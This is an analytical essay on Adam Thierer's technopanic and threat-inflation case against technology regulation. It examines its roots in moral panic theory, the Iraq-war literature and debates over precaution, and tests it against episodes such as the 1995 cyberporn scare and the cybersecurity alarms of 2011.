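# Technopanic, threat inflation and the permissionless-innovation case against AI regulation

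## Moral panics, threat inflation and the precautionary principle before 2012

The technopanic argument is a case against regulating new technologies, in recent years chiefly artificial intelligence. Adam Thierer and other American free-market policy writers have developed it since 2012. They argue that public fear of a new technology is usually much greater than the harm it does, and that politicians, journalists, campaigners and companies with something to gain exaggerate the threat. They conclude that laws written in response to this fear block useful inventions, so governments should let people try new technologies without asking permission and deal with harms as they occur.

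In 2012 Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He assembled the argument largely from other people's ideas. "Moral panic" came from British sociology, "threat inflation" from political scientists trying to explain the Iraq war, and the debate over precaution from environmental and health policy. The scholars who developed these ideas were asking different questions and disagreed among themselves. Some of their disagreements affect how much the combined argument can prove.

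### Moral panic and technopanic

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm that casts a group or practice as a threat to society, out of proportion to the harm it does. Stanley Cohen (1972) popularized the term in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of the mods and rockers, two British youth subcultures whose members had minor scuffles at Clacton and other seaside resorts in the 1960s. Cohen argued that the reaction to the scuffles made the young people behave worse and also spread alarm about youth in general.

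In Cohen's account, a moral panic begins when a condition, episode or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in stereotypes, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" rally to defend those values, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The episode then fades or leads to changes in the law. The "folk devil" at the centre of the panic is a stigmatised group whose conduct comes to represent the whole problem, as the mods' conduct did.

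That is a description more than a test. The American-published standard text, by the sociologists Erich Goode and Ben-Yehuda (Nachman Ben-Yehuda, first edition 1994), supplied five criteria:

- concern: anxiety about the conduct of some group rises;
- hostility: people turn against that group;
- consensus: they widely agree that the threat is real and serious;
- disproportionality: they worry more than "a realistic appraisal" of the threat would support;
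- volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and may subside as fast.

Disproportionality is the main criterion separating a moral panic from a justified alarm, which could meet the other four. Goode and Ben-Yehuda also accept that panics often have an objective basis, so a critic cannot show that a danger is imaginary by showing that people panicked over it.

Two objections from within sociology matter for the later use of the idea. David Garland argues in *On the Concept of Moral Panic* that the five criteria omit the moral side of the reaction, including the feeling that the offending conduct is a symptom of deeper decline. Without these, "moral panic" means only "overreaction". Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001, as summarised by Cavanagh (2008), that modern anxieties about risk differ from Cohen's panics because they have no settled folk devil. Blame shifts among companies, regulators and experts,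 a pattern Ungar called "roulette dynamics". Much worry about technology, such as fear of a chemical leak or a failing power grid, looks more like Ungar's picture than Cohen's because it has no fixed group to blame, as the mods were in Cohen's study.

Alice Marwick, then a doctoral student at New York University, applied the idea of moral panic to the internet in 2008 and coined the word "technopanic". She defined technopanics by three features: they focus on new media, currently computer-based media; they treat young people's use of those media as a sickness; and they lead to attempts to control either the young people or the companies that make the products. Her cases were the "cyberporn" scare of 1996 and the alarm over sexual predators on MySpace, then a leading social network. The MySpace alarm had led to a bill in Congress, the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have made schools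 and libraries block social networks, wikis and online forums.

Marwick, in *To Catch a Predator?*, grants that both panics had "their roots in legitimate concerns", and says that she is "not primarily concerned with the extent of the purported harms". Her evidence is mostly Congressional testimony and press coverage, which record what people said about predators but are weak evidence of how many there were. She does discuss the harm in one part of the paper, and judges that a small number of sensational cases drove the alarm. Still, calling a law an "extraordinary response", as she does, requires some measure of the problem it responds to.

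Thierer took up her term within six weeks, in *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (2008), a post on the technology policy group blog Technology Liberation Front. His later definition is looser. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to the use of new media or technologies, "especially by the young", though it includes some panics about privacy or security that have little to do with children. Read literally, this definition would cover an intense response to a serious danger. Thierer avoids this by calling a technopanic a kind of moral panic, which is by definition disproportionate, so anyone applying the term still has to show that the particular response was disproportionate.

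### Threat inflation and the Iraq war

Foreign policy scholars studied exaggerated fear separately. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) examines how the administration of George W. Bush persuaded most Americans in 2002 and 2003 that Iraq was dangerous enough to require a preventive war. Officials made four main claims: that Saddam Hussein would attack Americans regardless of the consequences for himself, that he was working with al-Qa'ida, that he was close to having nuclear weapons, and that he held chemical and biological weapons he could use against Americans. Virtually none of this proved true. Much of the contrary evidence existed before the war, including an October 2002 intelligence estimate that judged an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United States unlikely.

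Estimates of danger are always uncertain, and a cautious official may honestly lean towards the worse end of the range. Kaufmann offered four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution. Officials make claims beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible. They assert the worst case on several largely unrelated factual questions. They hold reassuring intelligence to a stricter standard than alarming intelligence. Or they argue in a circle, as when they cited Hussein's hostile intentions as proof that he had the weapons, and the weapons as proof of his intentions. Kaufmann found all four in the Iraq case. Honest mistakes on unrelated questions should not all fall on the same side, so an outsider can check for the second sign without secret information. That perhaps makes it the most useful of the four outside foreign policy.

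Kaufmann also asked why open debate, the "marketplace of ideas" that supposedly weeds out bad arguments in a democracy, failed to correct the claims. He gave five reasons. The administration reframed the issue from containing a regional aggressor to stopping a terrorist attack on America. It controlled the intelligence agencies and released what suited it. The presidency carries an authority on foreign affairs that outside critics lack. The press, independent experts and the opposition party did not do their job, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 had left the public less sceptical. At least two of these advantages, control over secrets and the authority of the presidency, belong to governments and not to campaign groups or worried professors, so Kaufmann's explanation does not automatically apply to every public warning about a technology. It was disputed even for Iraq, and *Selling the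 Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) set out competing accounts of what had gone wrong in the debate.

Technology writers later borrowed their definition of threat inflation from a 2009 essay collection, *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*. In it, Thrall and Cramer define the term as "the attempt by elites to create concern for a threat" beyond the scope and urgency that "a disinterested analysis would justify". They add that many scholars, including some of their contributors, find this definition imperfect. They sort explanations of threat inflation into four schools. Realists think leaders cannot know an enemy's intentions and so reasonably plan for the worst. Psychological theorists blame common errors of reasoning. Scholars of domestic politics look at who gains votes, budgets or influence from a threat. Constructivists look at how a society's national identity and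 values shape what it considers dangerous.

The realists' position makes the concept of threat inflation hard to use in policy arguments. They hold that a supposed case of inflation is usually a disagreement about how likely or important the worst case is, and that nobody can settle at the time which estimates are outside the plausible range. In a 2011 review of the book, Sarah Kreps also worried that so much of it concerns Iraq that readers who generalise from it may overestimate how often threat inflation happens.

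### Where the two theories differ

Moral panic and threat inflation both describe excessive fear, but they differ in who starts the alarm. Elites start threat inflation by definition, while moral panics can begin in several ways. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, in a typology summarised by the reference publisher EBSCO, distinguish panics that interest groups spread, panics that elites engineer and panics that rise from the grassroots. Critcher's *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008) treats the British and American versions of the theory as two models, each with its own agents and causes.

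Evidence also suggests that elites matter less than the theory of threat inflation implies. In *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat*, Mueller (2018) examined American reactions to the September 11 attacks, the rise of ISIS and the Iraq war, and found the public "not very manipulable" on such prominent issues. Once people were afraid, leaders and the media did better by catering to the fear than by trying to reduce it. Kreps similarly observes that the public already supported the Iraq war before the administration began to argue for it. If Mueller and Kreps are right, removing the people who exaggerate threats would calm the public less than the word "inflation" suggests.

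Participants in a grassroots panic believe what they are saying, but scholars dispute whether people who inflate a threat do, even in the best-documented case, Iraq. Kaufmann thought officials chose intelligence for its political usefulness, while the political scientist Robert Jervis thought most of them sincerely misread scattered evidence in the light of Hussein's record. The difference matters because charges of bad faith and error need different evidence. Proof that a speaker profits from alarm is some reason to examine the claim more closely, but it does not show that the claim is wrong.

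Moral panic and threat inflation also have different standards for excessive alarm. Sociologists of moral panic compare the level of concern with the harm, which they can at least try to count in a case like child abduction. Kaufmann compares what officials claimed with what the evidence supported at the time. A warning about a real danger can therefore be inflated, and an honest warning can turn out to be mistaken. If a technology's worst effects lie in the future, their harm can't yet be counted, so only something like Kaufmann's standard is available. That standard assumes there are disinterested experts who broadly agree on the range of plausible outcomes.

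### Precaution, anticipation and resilience

The free-market writers argue that fear does its lasting damage when it becomes policy through the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require limits on an activity before anyone has proven that it does harm. In *Understanding the Precautionary Principle and Its Threat to Human Welfare* (2009), H. Sterling Burnett, a critic from a free-market think tank, traces all versions of the principle to the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry.

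Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is simply no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, lack of full certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version leaves officials free to weigh costs, and few people object to it. The strong version puts the burden of proof on innovators, who must show that a product is safe before selling it. For this version, critics usually cite the Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 conference that the Science and Environmental Health Network co-sponsored. Burnett notes that makers of prescription drugs and pesticides had long had to test their products before selling them. He objects to extending and tightening such requirements, above all in Europe, where eight countries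 kept national bans on genetically modified crops that the European Commission had approved.

The strong version of the precautionary principle has a logical problem. Burnett cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's observation that proving something will never do harm would require a theorem showing that the harm is contrary to the laws of nature. In practice, a regulator has to accept weaker proof, so the outcome depends on how much proof the regulator requires.

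The law professor Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to the precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and elsewhere. He argued that a rule against any step that might cause serious harm, until someone shows it to be safe, would forbid every option. If regulators keep a new drug off the market, patients may die for want of it, and if they approve it, others may die from its side effects. Nobody can show that either course is free of serious risk, so the rule forbids approving the drug, banning it and doing nothing. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they focus on the vivid risks of the new thing and overlook the risks of going without it. He did not oppose regulation in general, and from 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews federal rules.

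A defender can answer that the principle applies only to new activities and not to the decision to restrain them. That removes the contradiction but ignores the harms of the status quo, and it is hard to see why a sick patient should accept that. The objection does not apply to the weak version of the principle, however, and it does not tell a regulator which of two risks to prefer. Sunstein himself later defended a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophe.

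Wildavsky had already offered an alternative in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasted two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting particular harms and preventing them. Resilience means coping with harms once they appear, by learning, adapting and recovering. A town that builds a wall against a forecast flood is practicing anticipation, while its savings, engineers and good hospital help it deal with a flood, fire or epidemic it did not foresee. Wildavsky thought modern governments relied too much on anticipation. He argued that most predicted dangers never arrive, and that money spent on them is then unavailable for the ones that do. He also argued that a society that lets people try only what is guaranteed to be safe stops finding out what is dangerous.

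He recommended anticipation where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it, and favoured resilience more as either kind of knowledge decreased. He also assumed that a society survives most of its errors and can learn from them.

### Cybersecurity, 2011

The concept of threat inflation entered technology policy through *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011), a working paper that the Mercatus Center published in April 2011. It compared the alarm in Washington about cyberattacks with the run-up to the Iraq war. Several bills then before Congress would have given the federal government a larger role in securing private networks, and their supporters described the threat in terms of mass destruction. Senator Carl Levin had said that cyberattacks could approach "weapons of mass destruction in their effects".

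Brito and Watkins reviewed the public evidence and found little to support talk on that scale. A commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had reported that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day, which Brito and Watkins compared to trying doorknobs. The 2010 bestseller *Cyber War*, by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, described a hypothetical fifteen-minute attack that could kill several thousand Americans, but its verifiable examples were mostly floods of traffic that temporarily knocked websites offline. Clarke and Knake also suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the 2003 blackout in the American Northeast, although an official American and Canadian inquiry had ruled out malicious software and listed overgrown trees among the causes. They blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil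 that three Brazilian investigations had attributed to soot and dust on the insulators.

The closest parallel with Iraq was that politicians cited press reports based on anonymous government sources. In 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney cited a *New York Times* story about Iraqi aluminium tubes that relied on anonymous sources in his own administration. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, on the word of unnamed intelligence officials, that Chinese and Russian spies had penetrated the electricity grid, and Senator Susan Collins then cited press reports of this when she introduced a cybersecurity bill. In both cases the evidence was secret, so the public could not check it.

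Brito and Watkins also pointed to an economic motive for threat inflation. They saw a "cyber-industrial complex" forming as Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other defence contractors opened cybersecurity divisions, and likened it to the "military-industrial complex" that Dwight Eisenhower had warned of in 1961. Mike McConnell, who warned in the *Washington Post* that the United States was losing a cyberwar, was a former head of the National Security Agency and by then a vice president of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

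Brito and Watkins' conclusion was more moderate than the comparison with Iraq suggests. They accepted that cyber threats existed and did not rule out regulation, but they wanted the government to publish verifiable evidence first and then follow its own procedure for new rules: identify a market failure, consider alternatives, and compare costs and benefits. In the journal version, which is more careful still, they call the security risks from criminals and hostile states "no doubt real and pressing" and criticize claims of an almost existential threat.

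Jeremy Epstein replied in *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that if someone rattles your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. He accepted that the 2003 blackout was an accident and not the work of hackers, but thought an adversary could cause one deliberately. He also agreed that contractors were chasing the money, but pointed out that researchers had been discussing the problems long before the contractors arrived.

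Brito and Watkins had the stronger case on the particular incidents, since the inquiries they cited settle what caused those blackouts. Epstein's point about motive also seems right, and it limits what the "cyber-industrial complex" argument can prove. They disagreed most about secrecy. Epstein wanted to rely on the judgement of security experts where hard numbers were unavailable, much as governments rely on experts in espionage. Brito and Watkins thought Iraq had shown the danger of doing that.

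Brito and Watkins had thanked Thierer, their colleague at Mercatus, for comments on a draft. In March 2012, Thierer announced a working paper that extended their analysis beyond cybersecurity, in Technology Liberation Front's *Cybersecurity Threat Inflation Watch*.

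## The 2012 paper that joined the two ideas

The Mercatus Center released Thierer's working paper in February 2012, and the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology* published a revised version in 2013. The paper is about 80 pages long and covers the internet and information technology, mainly children's safety online, privacy, cybersecurity and the power of large media companies. Thierer thinks debates about all of these go wrong in the same way, starting with an appeal to fear.

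### The appeal to fear

Thierer took the logical form of the argument from a textbook, *Fundamentals of Critical Argumentation* (2006), by the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton. A fear appeal, in Walton's scheme, has two premises and a conclusion:

- Fearful situation premise: here is a situation that is frightening to you.
- Conditional premise: if you do A, the bad consequences in that situation will happen to you.
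- Conclusion: you should not do A.

Many of Walton's examples are public-safety advertisements. In one Canadian ad against drunk driving, a teenager crashes his car after a party, his girlfriend dies, and he has to tell her parents.

Thierer puts the case against violent media into this form. The frightening situation is that violent films, television or games will make children violent in real life. The conditional premise is that if we let children play violent games, they will later behave aggressively or commit violence. The conclusion is that we should not let them see or play such media.

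He makes four objections. First, the premises may lack solid evidence. Researchers still disputed whether watching violence leads to real violence, and a crime that follows an evening of video games was not necessarily caused by them. Second, other things also influence behaviour, such as a child's upbringing, family and mental state. Third, children differ, and many watch violent films without harm. Fourth, even if some violent media affect some children, it does not follow that the government should restrict them, because parents can screen what their children watch or teach them about it.

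The fourth objection is the best, because it holds even if the premises are true. The first two amount to a single, fair demand for proof of causation. The third is weaker, because it refutes the claim that all children react alike, which a campaigner need not make. Food labelling rules, for example, protect the small number of people with a serious peanut allergy, and nobody objects to them on the grounds that most people can eat peanuts.

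Thierer also words his opponents' premises in a way that makes them easier to attack. Walton's first premise is only a description of something frightening, while Thierer's already includes the claim that the media cause the violence, so his two premises are nearly the same. In the working paper, his version of the argument for cybersecurity regulation had the premise that one cyberattack eventually "could be catastrophic". In the journal it became "will be catastrophic", which is harder to defend. A supporter of regulation does not need the stronger claim, because precautions can be reasonable even when a disaster is unlikely, as with insuring a house against fire.

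### Whether fear appeals are fallacies

Thierer says that these forms of argument are common in technology policy "even though they are logical fallacies or based on outright myths". Walton, his source for the scheme, disagrees. He writes on the same page as the scheme that fear appeals "can be judged to be reasonable enough" when someone uses them to urge a practical action that really is prudent, such as wearing a seat belt or giving up smoking. He supplies three questions for testing them: whether the situation is really something to fear, whether not doing A will prevent the bad consequences, and how likely those consequences are if one does A. Thierer reproduces the scheme without the questions, although he raises some of the same points in his own objections.

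A fear appeal with true, well-supported premises is therefore an ordinary argument from consequences. It fails if its premises are false or unsupported, which one can learn only from the evidence on video games or hackers, not from the form of the argument. According to Snoeck Henkemans (2001), in a review of Walton's earlier book *Scare Tactics*, Walton held that weak support is not enough to make an argument a fallacy, and that a critic must show a severe systematic error or a deceptive tactic that defeats the purpose of the discussion. Other scholars have found uses for fear appeals. *Scaring the Public* (2012), a paper on public health, treats them as heuristics, or shortcuts in reasoning about health problems.

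Thierer's objection has some merit. Walton also thought fear appeals were out of place in what he called a critical discussion, where people are trying to settle whether a claim is true. Some of the logicians he discussed argued similarly, in writing about threats, that bad consequences can be a reason to do something but not a reason to believe something. The horror of a school shooting is not evidence that video games caused it. A senator who answers a question about evidence by describing a massacre has made an error of reasoning, and Thierer is right to complain about speeches like that. But such errors do not make fear appeals fallacious as a form of argument.

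Thierer also mentions the argument from threat, or *argumentum ad baculum*, as a close variant of the fear appeal. None of his worked examples is a threat, because a person who makes a threat says they will cause the harm themselves, while critics of video games, for example, only warn that the games will make children violent. Walton (2014) points out in *A Dialectical Analysis of the Ad Baculum Fallacy* that even threats are often legitimate. Unions and managers both make them in contract talks, and everyone accepts this as normal bargaining.

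### From inflated threat to precautionary law

Thierer joins the two older theories in a sequence, in which threat inflation produces technopanics and technopanics lead to precautionary law. He calls technopanics "the real-world manifestations of fear appeal arguments" and threat inflation the rhetorical device "most crucial" to all of them. When a panic takes hold, people demand that the government "do something", and he sees the strong version of the precautionary principle as the logical extension of this state of mind.

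Any step can fail, and several of the panics he describes ended without a law. More fear doesn't always produce more demand for action either. *Scare Tactics* drew on a model from social science in which people act on a warning only if they believe the danger is real and the recommended remedy looks feasible and easy. Otherwise they try to manage their fear and leave the danger alone. An exaggerated threat with no obvious remedy might therefore lead to no action. A legislature can also adopt a precautionary rule calmly, after hearings and cost estimates, in which case other people's panic is no argument against the rule.

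A more serious difficulty is that a threat can only be "inflated" in comparison with some estimate of its true size. Thrall and Cramer's definition, which Thierer quotes, refers to what a disinterested analysis would justify. Thierer leaves this standard out of his own restatement. He describes threat inflation as the use of frightening rhetoric to exaggerate a technology's potential harm "artificially", and says such rhetoric is false or out of proportion to "the risk in question". Someone must already have estimated that risk, and Thierer does not say who should do it.

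Official statistics are enough to measure some harms, and Thierer uses federal figures for child abduction. For other harms, it is harder to decide whose estimate to trust. Thierer thinks academic researchers gain attention by spreading alarm, and he suspects government agencies of overstating the benefits of their rules. Companies would prefer a low estimate, and Thierer himself starts from a presumption in favour of experiment. In practice, he tends to trust researchers who found little harm and to look for motives in those who found a lot. Kaufmann counted it as a sign of threat inflation when officials held reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence. Holding alarming evidence to the stricter standard would lead to underestimating threats.

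There are no statistics yet on a really new technology. Hindsight can mislead too, because if a precaution works, the harm never happens and the warning looks exaggerated.

Thierer could answer that he doesn't need to know how big the threat is, only to show that the people who want a law have not supported their claims. This seems to me the best defense of the argument, since anyone can check whether evidence is missing without estimating the danger themselves. Brito and Watkins did much the same when they asked the government to publish verifiable evidence about cyberattacks. But calling a claim "unsupported" is a weaker charge than calling it "inflated". It gives a legislator good reason to ask for evidence before voting, but not to conclude that the danger is small.

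### Six causes and a cycle

Thierer then asks why pessimism is so common in debates about technology. People are poor judges of risk, he says, because vivid events such as plane crashes and shark attacks are easier to remember than car crashes and falls from ladders. He then lists six further causes.

Thierer's first explanation for technopanics is the generation gap. The sociologist David Finkelhor calls adults' exaggerated anxiety about how social change affects the young "juvenoia", and Thierer adds that parents forget they survived the media their own parents worried about. The second is nostalgia, along with what the economist Bryan Caplan calls "pessimistic bias", a tendency to overestimate economic problems and underestimate how well the economy is doing. The third is that bad news attracts readers, the fourth is that advocacy groups and companies can profit from fear, and the fifth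 is that academics and intellectuals often look down on the public's tastes.

The sixth cause is the "third-person effect", which the journalism scholar W. Phillips Davison described in 1983. People expect a persuasive message to influence others more than it influences them. Davison remarked that it is difficult to find a censor who admits to having been harmed by the material. Later studies found the effect in attitudes to material including television violence, rap lyrics and pornography. People wanted to limit others' access to the material while discounting its influence on themselves. This is probably the best supported of the six causes, and it is directly relevant to censorship. It is less relevant to cybersecurity, where an attacker can damage a machine regardless of what its owner thinks of other people's judgement.

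All six causes would operate whether or not a danger was real. Parents worry about drugs as well as comic books, and newspapers also print bad news that is true. Walton uses an example to show how much a suspicion of bias should count. In his imagined debate, Wilma argues that reports of damage from acid rain are exaggerated, until her opponent reveals that Wilma is a director of a coal company. Walton says the audience should now give her arguments less weight, but they might still be good arguments.

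Wilma's case also shows that people can have an interest in making a threat look smaller. Walton's other example is the Council for Tobacco Research, which cigarette manufacturers and others in the trade set up in 1954. It spent more than $240 million on research. When Congress debated warnings on cigarette packets in 1983, an offshoot of the council announced that the vast majority of smokers do not get lung cancer. Thierer explains in detail why people exaggerate dangers but gives no comparable account of why they play them down.

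He combines the six causes in what he calls a "fear cycle", in which individuals and organisations reinforce one another's alarm, "either wittingly or unwittingly". He based it on the "moral panic wheel" of Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Texas A&M University who had studied the supposed link between video games and school shootings. In Ferguson's account, activists and a small group of researchers promote the case against games. Some of the researchers have staked their reputations on it, and funding bodies are more likely to pay for research on a problem than for research that might find nothing to worry about. The media report the most negative results because they sell to an anxious public. Politicians then take up the issue, which appeals to religious voters on the right and to pacifists on the left. Most of the critics are over 35, and many admit they have never played the games.

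Thierer finds the same pattern in the work of Cass Sunstein and the economist Julian Simon. Sunstein had described "social cascades", in which people pass on gripping anecdotes and so strengthen the signal that influenced them. Simon had noticed that when experts make a gloomy claim about the environment, the media repeat it and it comes back as something that "everyone knows".

Panics end, even though a cycle like this should keep growing. Thierer suggests that new fears may crowd out old ones, journalists may lose interest, and people may get used to the technology. He also thinks panics about technology may be getting shorter and milder as new products arrive faster. He reasonably leaves the question for future study, but his theory explains how fear spreads and not how it stops, so it can't predict which fears will last long enough to become law.

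### What the merger gains and loses

Combining the two theories lets Thierer use threat inflation to help explain where frightening claims come from and moral panic to help explain why people are ready to believe them. He also doesn't have to show who started a panic or whether they were sincere. The fear cycle is compatible with Mueller's view that leaders mostly cater to fears the public already has.

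The cycle can describe almost any public alarm. Doctors, campaigners, journalists and politicians also reinforced one another's warnings about smoking. Distinguishing that case from the campaign against video games requires evidence about the harm, which the cycle doesn't provide.

The two theories also need different evidence. Much of Thierer's evidence is quotations from activists, columnists and members of Congress, which can help to show that people exaggerated a threat but are weak evidence that the public was unusually afraid. On media mergers, he quotes alarmed commentators but offers no evidence that ordinary people were frightened. He sometimes offers evidence of wider alarm, such as the 410 votes in the House of Representatives for the Deleting Online Predators Act, though that vote is better evidence of what politicians thought was popular than of what the public felt.

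The remedy also depends on the diagnosis. If officials are exaggerating, the answer is to make them publish their evidence. If parents are sincerely worried about something unfamiliar, better information and time may help. Thierer mostly recommends the second kind of remedy, education, but in his conclusion he blames some fears on activists, academics and policymakers who inflate them on purpose to gain power. Teaching children to use the internet carefully would do little to stop them.

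### The harms of panic

Thierer gives four reasons to worry about panics even if they pass. Panics make people suspicious of one another. For example, he says fear of strangers has made people wary of any man near children. False alarms also damage trust in the press, government and advocacy groups that raise them. Panics distract people from more serious risks. And they encourage governments to control information, which can stifle speech and innovation.

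He supports these harms with only a few examples, and the second and fourth are in tension. If repeated false alarms teach the public to ignore warnings, later alarms should be less likely to produce laws. Both could still happen, since legislators may respond to campaigners long after the public has stopped listening. The third harm, distraction, matters most for policy, but it depends on the missing baseline, because one has to know which risks are serious before saying that people neglect them.

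### Hammers and uranium

The second half of the paper is about what to do. Thierer arranges the possible responses to a technological risk along a range, from the most restrictive to the least:

- prohibition: eliminating the risk by banning a product, controlling information or censoring it;
- anticipatory regulation: limiting how people use a technology by means short of a ban, such as licences or restrictive default settings;
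- resilience: helping people deal with the risk through education, labelling, transparency and tools for protecting themselves;
- adaptation: learning to live with the risk through trial and error, experience and social norms.

The first two work from the top down and the other two from the bottom up. His example of adaptation is the hammer. Hammers break fingers, and on rare occasions people have used them to kill. Yet governments do not license hammers or require safety courses. They expect people to learn from their mistakes. Society treats knives, saws and drills much the same way.

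At the other end is uranium, for which Thierer accepts that prohibition is "potentially the right answer". Governments do not let most citizens own it, because its unrestricted use could cause catastrophic destruction or loss of life. (The example is a little loose. Companies mine and process uranium under government licence, which on his scale is anticipatory regulation.)

Thierer accepts the restriction on uranium because of what private owners could do with it, without asking whether any have actually killed anyone. Elsewhere he says that prohibition or anticipatory regulation must rest on "evidence of clear harm or market failure". The two positions are compatible if clear evidence that a catastrophe is possible counts as evidence of clear harm, but he does not say that it does. Once he has accepted this exception, he can't reject every precaution on principle. When someone claims that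 a new technology is more like uranium than like a hammer, he has to dispute the claim on the evidence, which again requires someone to estimate the threat.

Thierer calls uranium an extreme case and says that most real debates are between anticipatory regulation and resilience. He is surely right, but this weakens one of his main arguments. He relies on Sunstein's and Wildavsky's objections to requiring proof that a product is harmless, and on his own scale that requirement belongs under prohibition. Licences, safety standards and restrictive default settings do not usually require proof of perfect safety, so he needs other reasons to reject them.

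One of his two arguments is that people learn by making mistakes, which he illustrates with playgrounds. Schools and parks in the United States had removed climbing frames for fear of injuries and lawsuits. The Norwegian psychologist Ellen Sandseter argued that children need to meet risks and master them gradually, and research showed that a child hurt in a fall before the age of nine was less likely to be afraid of heights as a teenager. A study of 34 daycare centres found that stricter licensing codes had made playgrounds less challenging and less interesting, which may have reduced how much exercise children got. This is good evidence that safety rules can do hidden harm, but playgrounds suit resilience unusually well, because most falls are minor and the children who fall can try again.

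The other reason is that controlling information has become very difficult. Digital copies are cheap and exact, networks have no central point of control, and ordinary users publish enormous amounts of material. So even where a fear is justified, Thierer argues, a law against the spread of information may impose heavy burdens and achieve little. This is one of his stronger points because it holds whether or not anyone has panicked. He can consistently call regulation both futile and a grave danger to innovation, because a law can easily miss offenders abroad and still burden the companies that obey it. But the argument is specific to information and doesn't extend to physical materials such as uranium, which is hard to get and can't be copied.

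### The framework for policymakers

Thierer ends with a four-step procedure for policymakers. First, they should define the problem and establish that there is real harm or a market failure. Second, they should consider constitutional limits, weigh the costs and benefits of regulating, and ask whether existing law on contracts, property or fraud would be enough. Third, they should look for less restrictive alternatives, such as education or disclosure. For example, when American mobile phone customers complained of unexpectedly large bills, the companies agreed to send alerts before customers exceeded their monthly allowance, which Thierer thinks was better than regulating prices. Fourth, if they regulate, they should measure the results and let rules expire unless someone can justify keeping them.

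Much of this is sensible, and people who favour more regulation could accept most of it. Thierer approves of some government action, including disclosure rules and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The disagreement is mostly about the first step. He wants a "high bar" for proof of harm and does not count a feeling that online advertising is "creepy" as harm. He also says in this step that no media content or online speech poses a direct threat to adults or children, which answers a question the procedure is supposed to settle.

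The framework also largely leaves out the risk of waiting. Requiring evidence before acting makes sense when the possible harm is small or reversible, but when it might be large and sudden, that risk belongs in the second step along with the costs of regulation. Thierer would reply that new technologies "almost always make us safer, healthier, and smarter", so blocking them is the greater danger. That may well be true on average, but his own uranium example shows that he does not apply it to every case.

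He also anticipates the complaint that he ignores real dangers. He says that cyberattacks have happened and will happen again, that data breaches can do people serious economic harm, and that some planning for the worst is reasonable. He favours a presumption in favour of experiment, with exceptions for particular cases, so critics are wrong to say he denies all risk.

The economist Lynne Kiesling, in *How Fear Affects Policy*, welcomed the working paper soon after it appeared and proposed two further applications. One was the security state, the subject from which the idea of threat inflation came. She thought that defence companies and politicians afraid of looking "soft on terror" kept the public believing in an exaggerated threat. The other was smart electricity meters, which send readings by radio. Some customers believed that the signals made them ill, and California and Maine let people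 refuse the meters, although Kiesling saw no scientific evidence for the illness. In this case she did have a baseline, in the research on health effects. The outcome was fairly mild because customers could still choose a smart meter, which is closer to the individual choice that Thierer recommends than to a ban.

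## How the paper's examples have held up

Thierer illustrated his theory with episodes in which, he argued, alarm about information technology had far exceeded the danger. He relied mainly on five: the 1995 scare over online pornography, the fear of sexual predators on MySpace, the related fear of abduction by strangers, a 2004 dispute over Google's email service, and a supposed Russian attack on an Illinois water pump in 2011. His account of each is mostly accurate, but his wider conclusions have held up unevenly, and worst in cybersecurity.

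### Cyberporn

In July 1995 *Time* magazine published a cover story about "cyberporn" that relied on a study by Martin Rimm, a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate. According to Thierer, Rimm reported that 83.5 percent of online images were pornographic. But Associated Press' *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995) explained that the figure applied only to pictures on part of Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, and that pornographic image files made up 3 percent of all Usenet messages. Rimm had also surveyed private "adult" bulletin boards, where customers had to prove their age and pay for each picture. Mike Godwin, a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, likened the study to surveying adult bookstores in Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble, a comparison that appears in the R Street Institute's *The ‘cyberporn’ scare of 1995, and the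 early Web’s corrective power*.

Senator Charles Grassley wrongly told the Senate that 83.5 percent of 900,000 images, "all on the Internet", were pornographic. Thierer's wording repeats part of this mistake. In *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015), the journalist who wrote the cover story, called it by far the worst of his career.

Thierer says the study was instrumental in the debate that led to the Communications Decency Act, which banned "indecent" material online. The study probably helped, but its role seems to have been smaller than that, because the Senate had attached its internet rules to a telecommunications bill in June 1995, before the *Time* story came out. Congress still finished the law in 1996, months after critics had discredited Rimm. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997.

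Parents who expected their children to come across pornography online were right, although the number was wrong. Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor reported in 2007 that 42 percent of American internet users aged 10 to 17 had seen online pornography in the past year. In a 2023 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 73 percent of teenagers said they had watched it. Researchers still disagree about how much harm this does. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to check their visitors' ages.

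### Predators and abductions

The Deleting Online Predators Act won 410 votes in the House in 2006 but died in the Senate. Its sponsors tried again in 2007 without getting a floor vote. Several state attorneys general called social networks a "predators' playground" and wanted websites to verify users' ages. Some companies that sold verification software lobbied for this too. None of the state bills to keep minors off social networks became law in that form.

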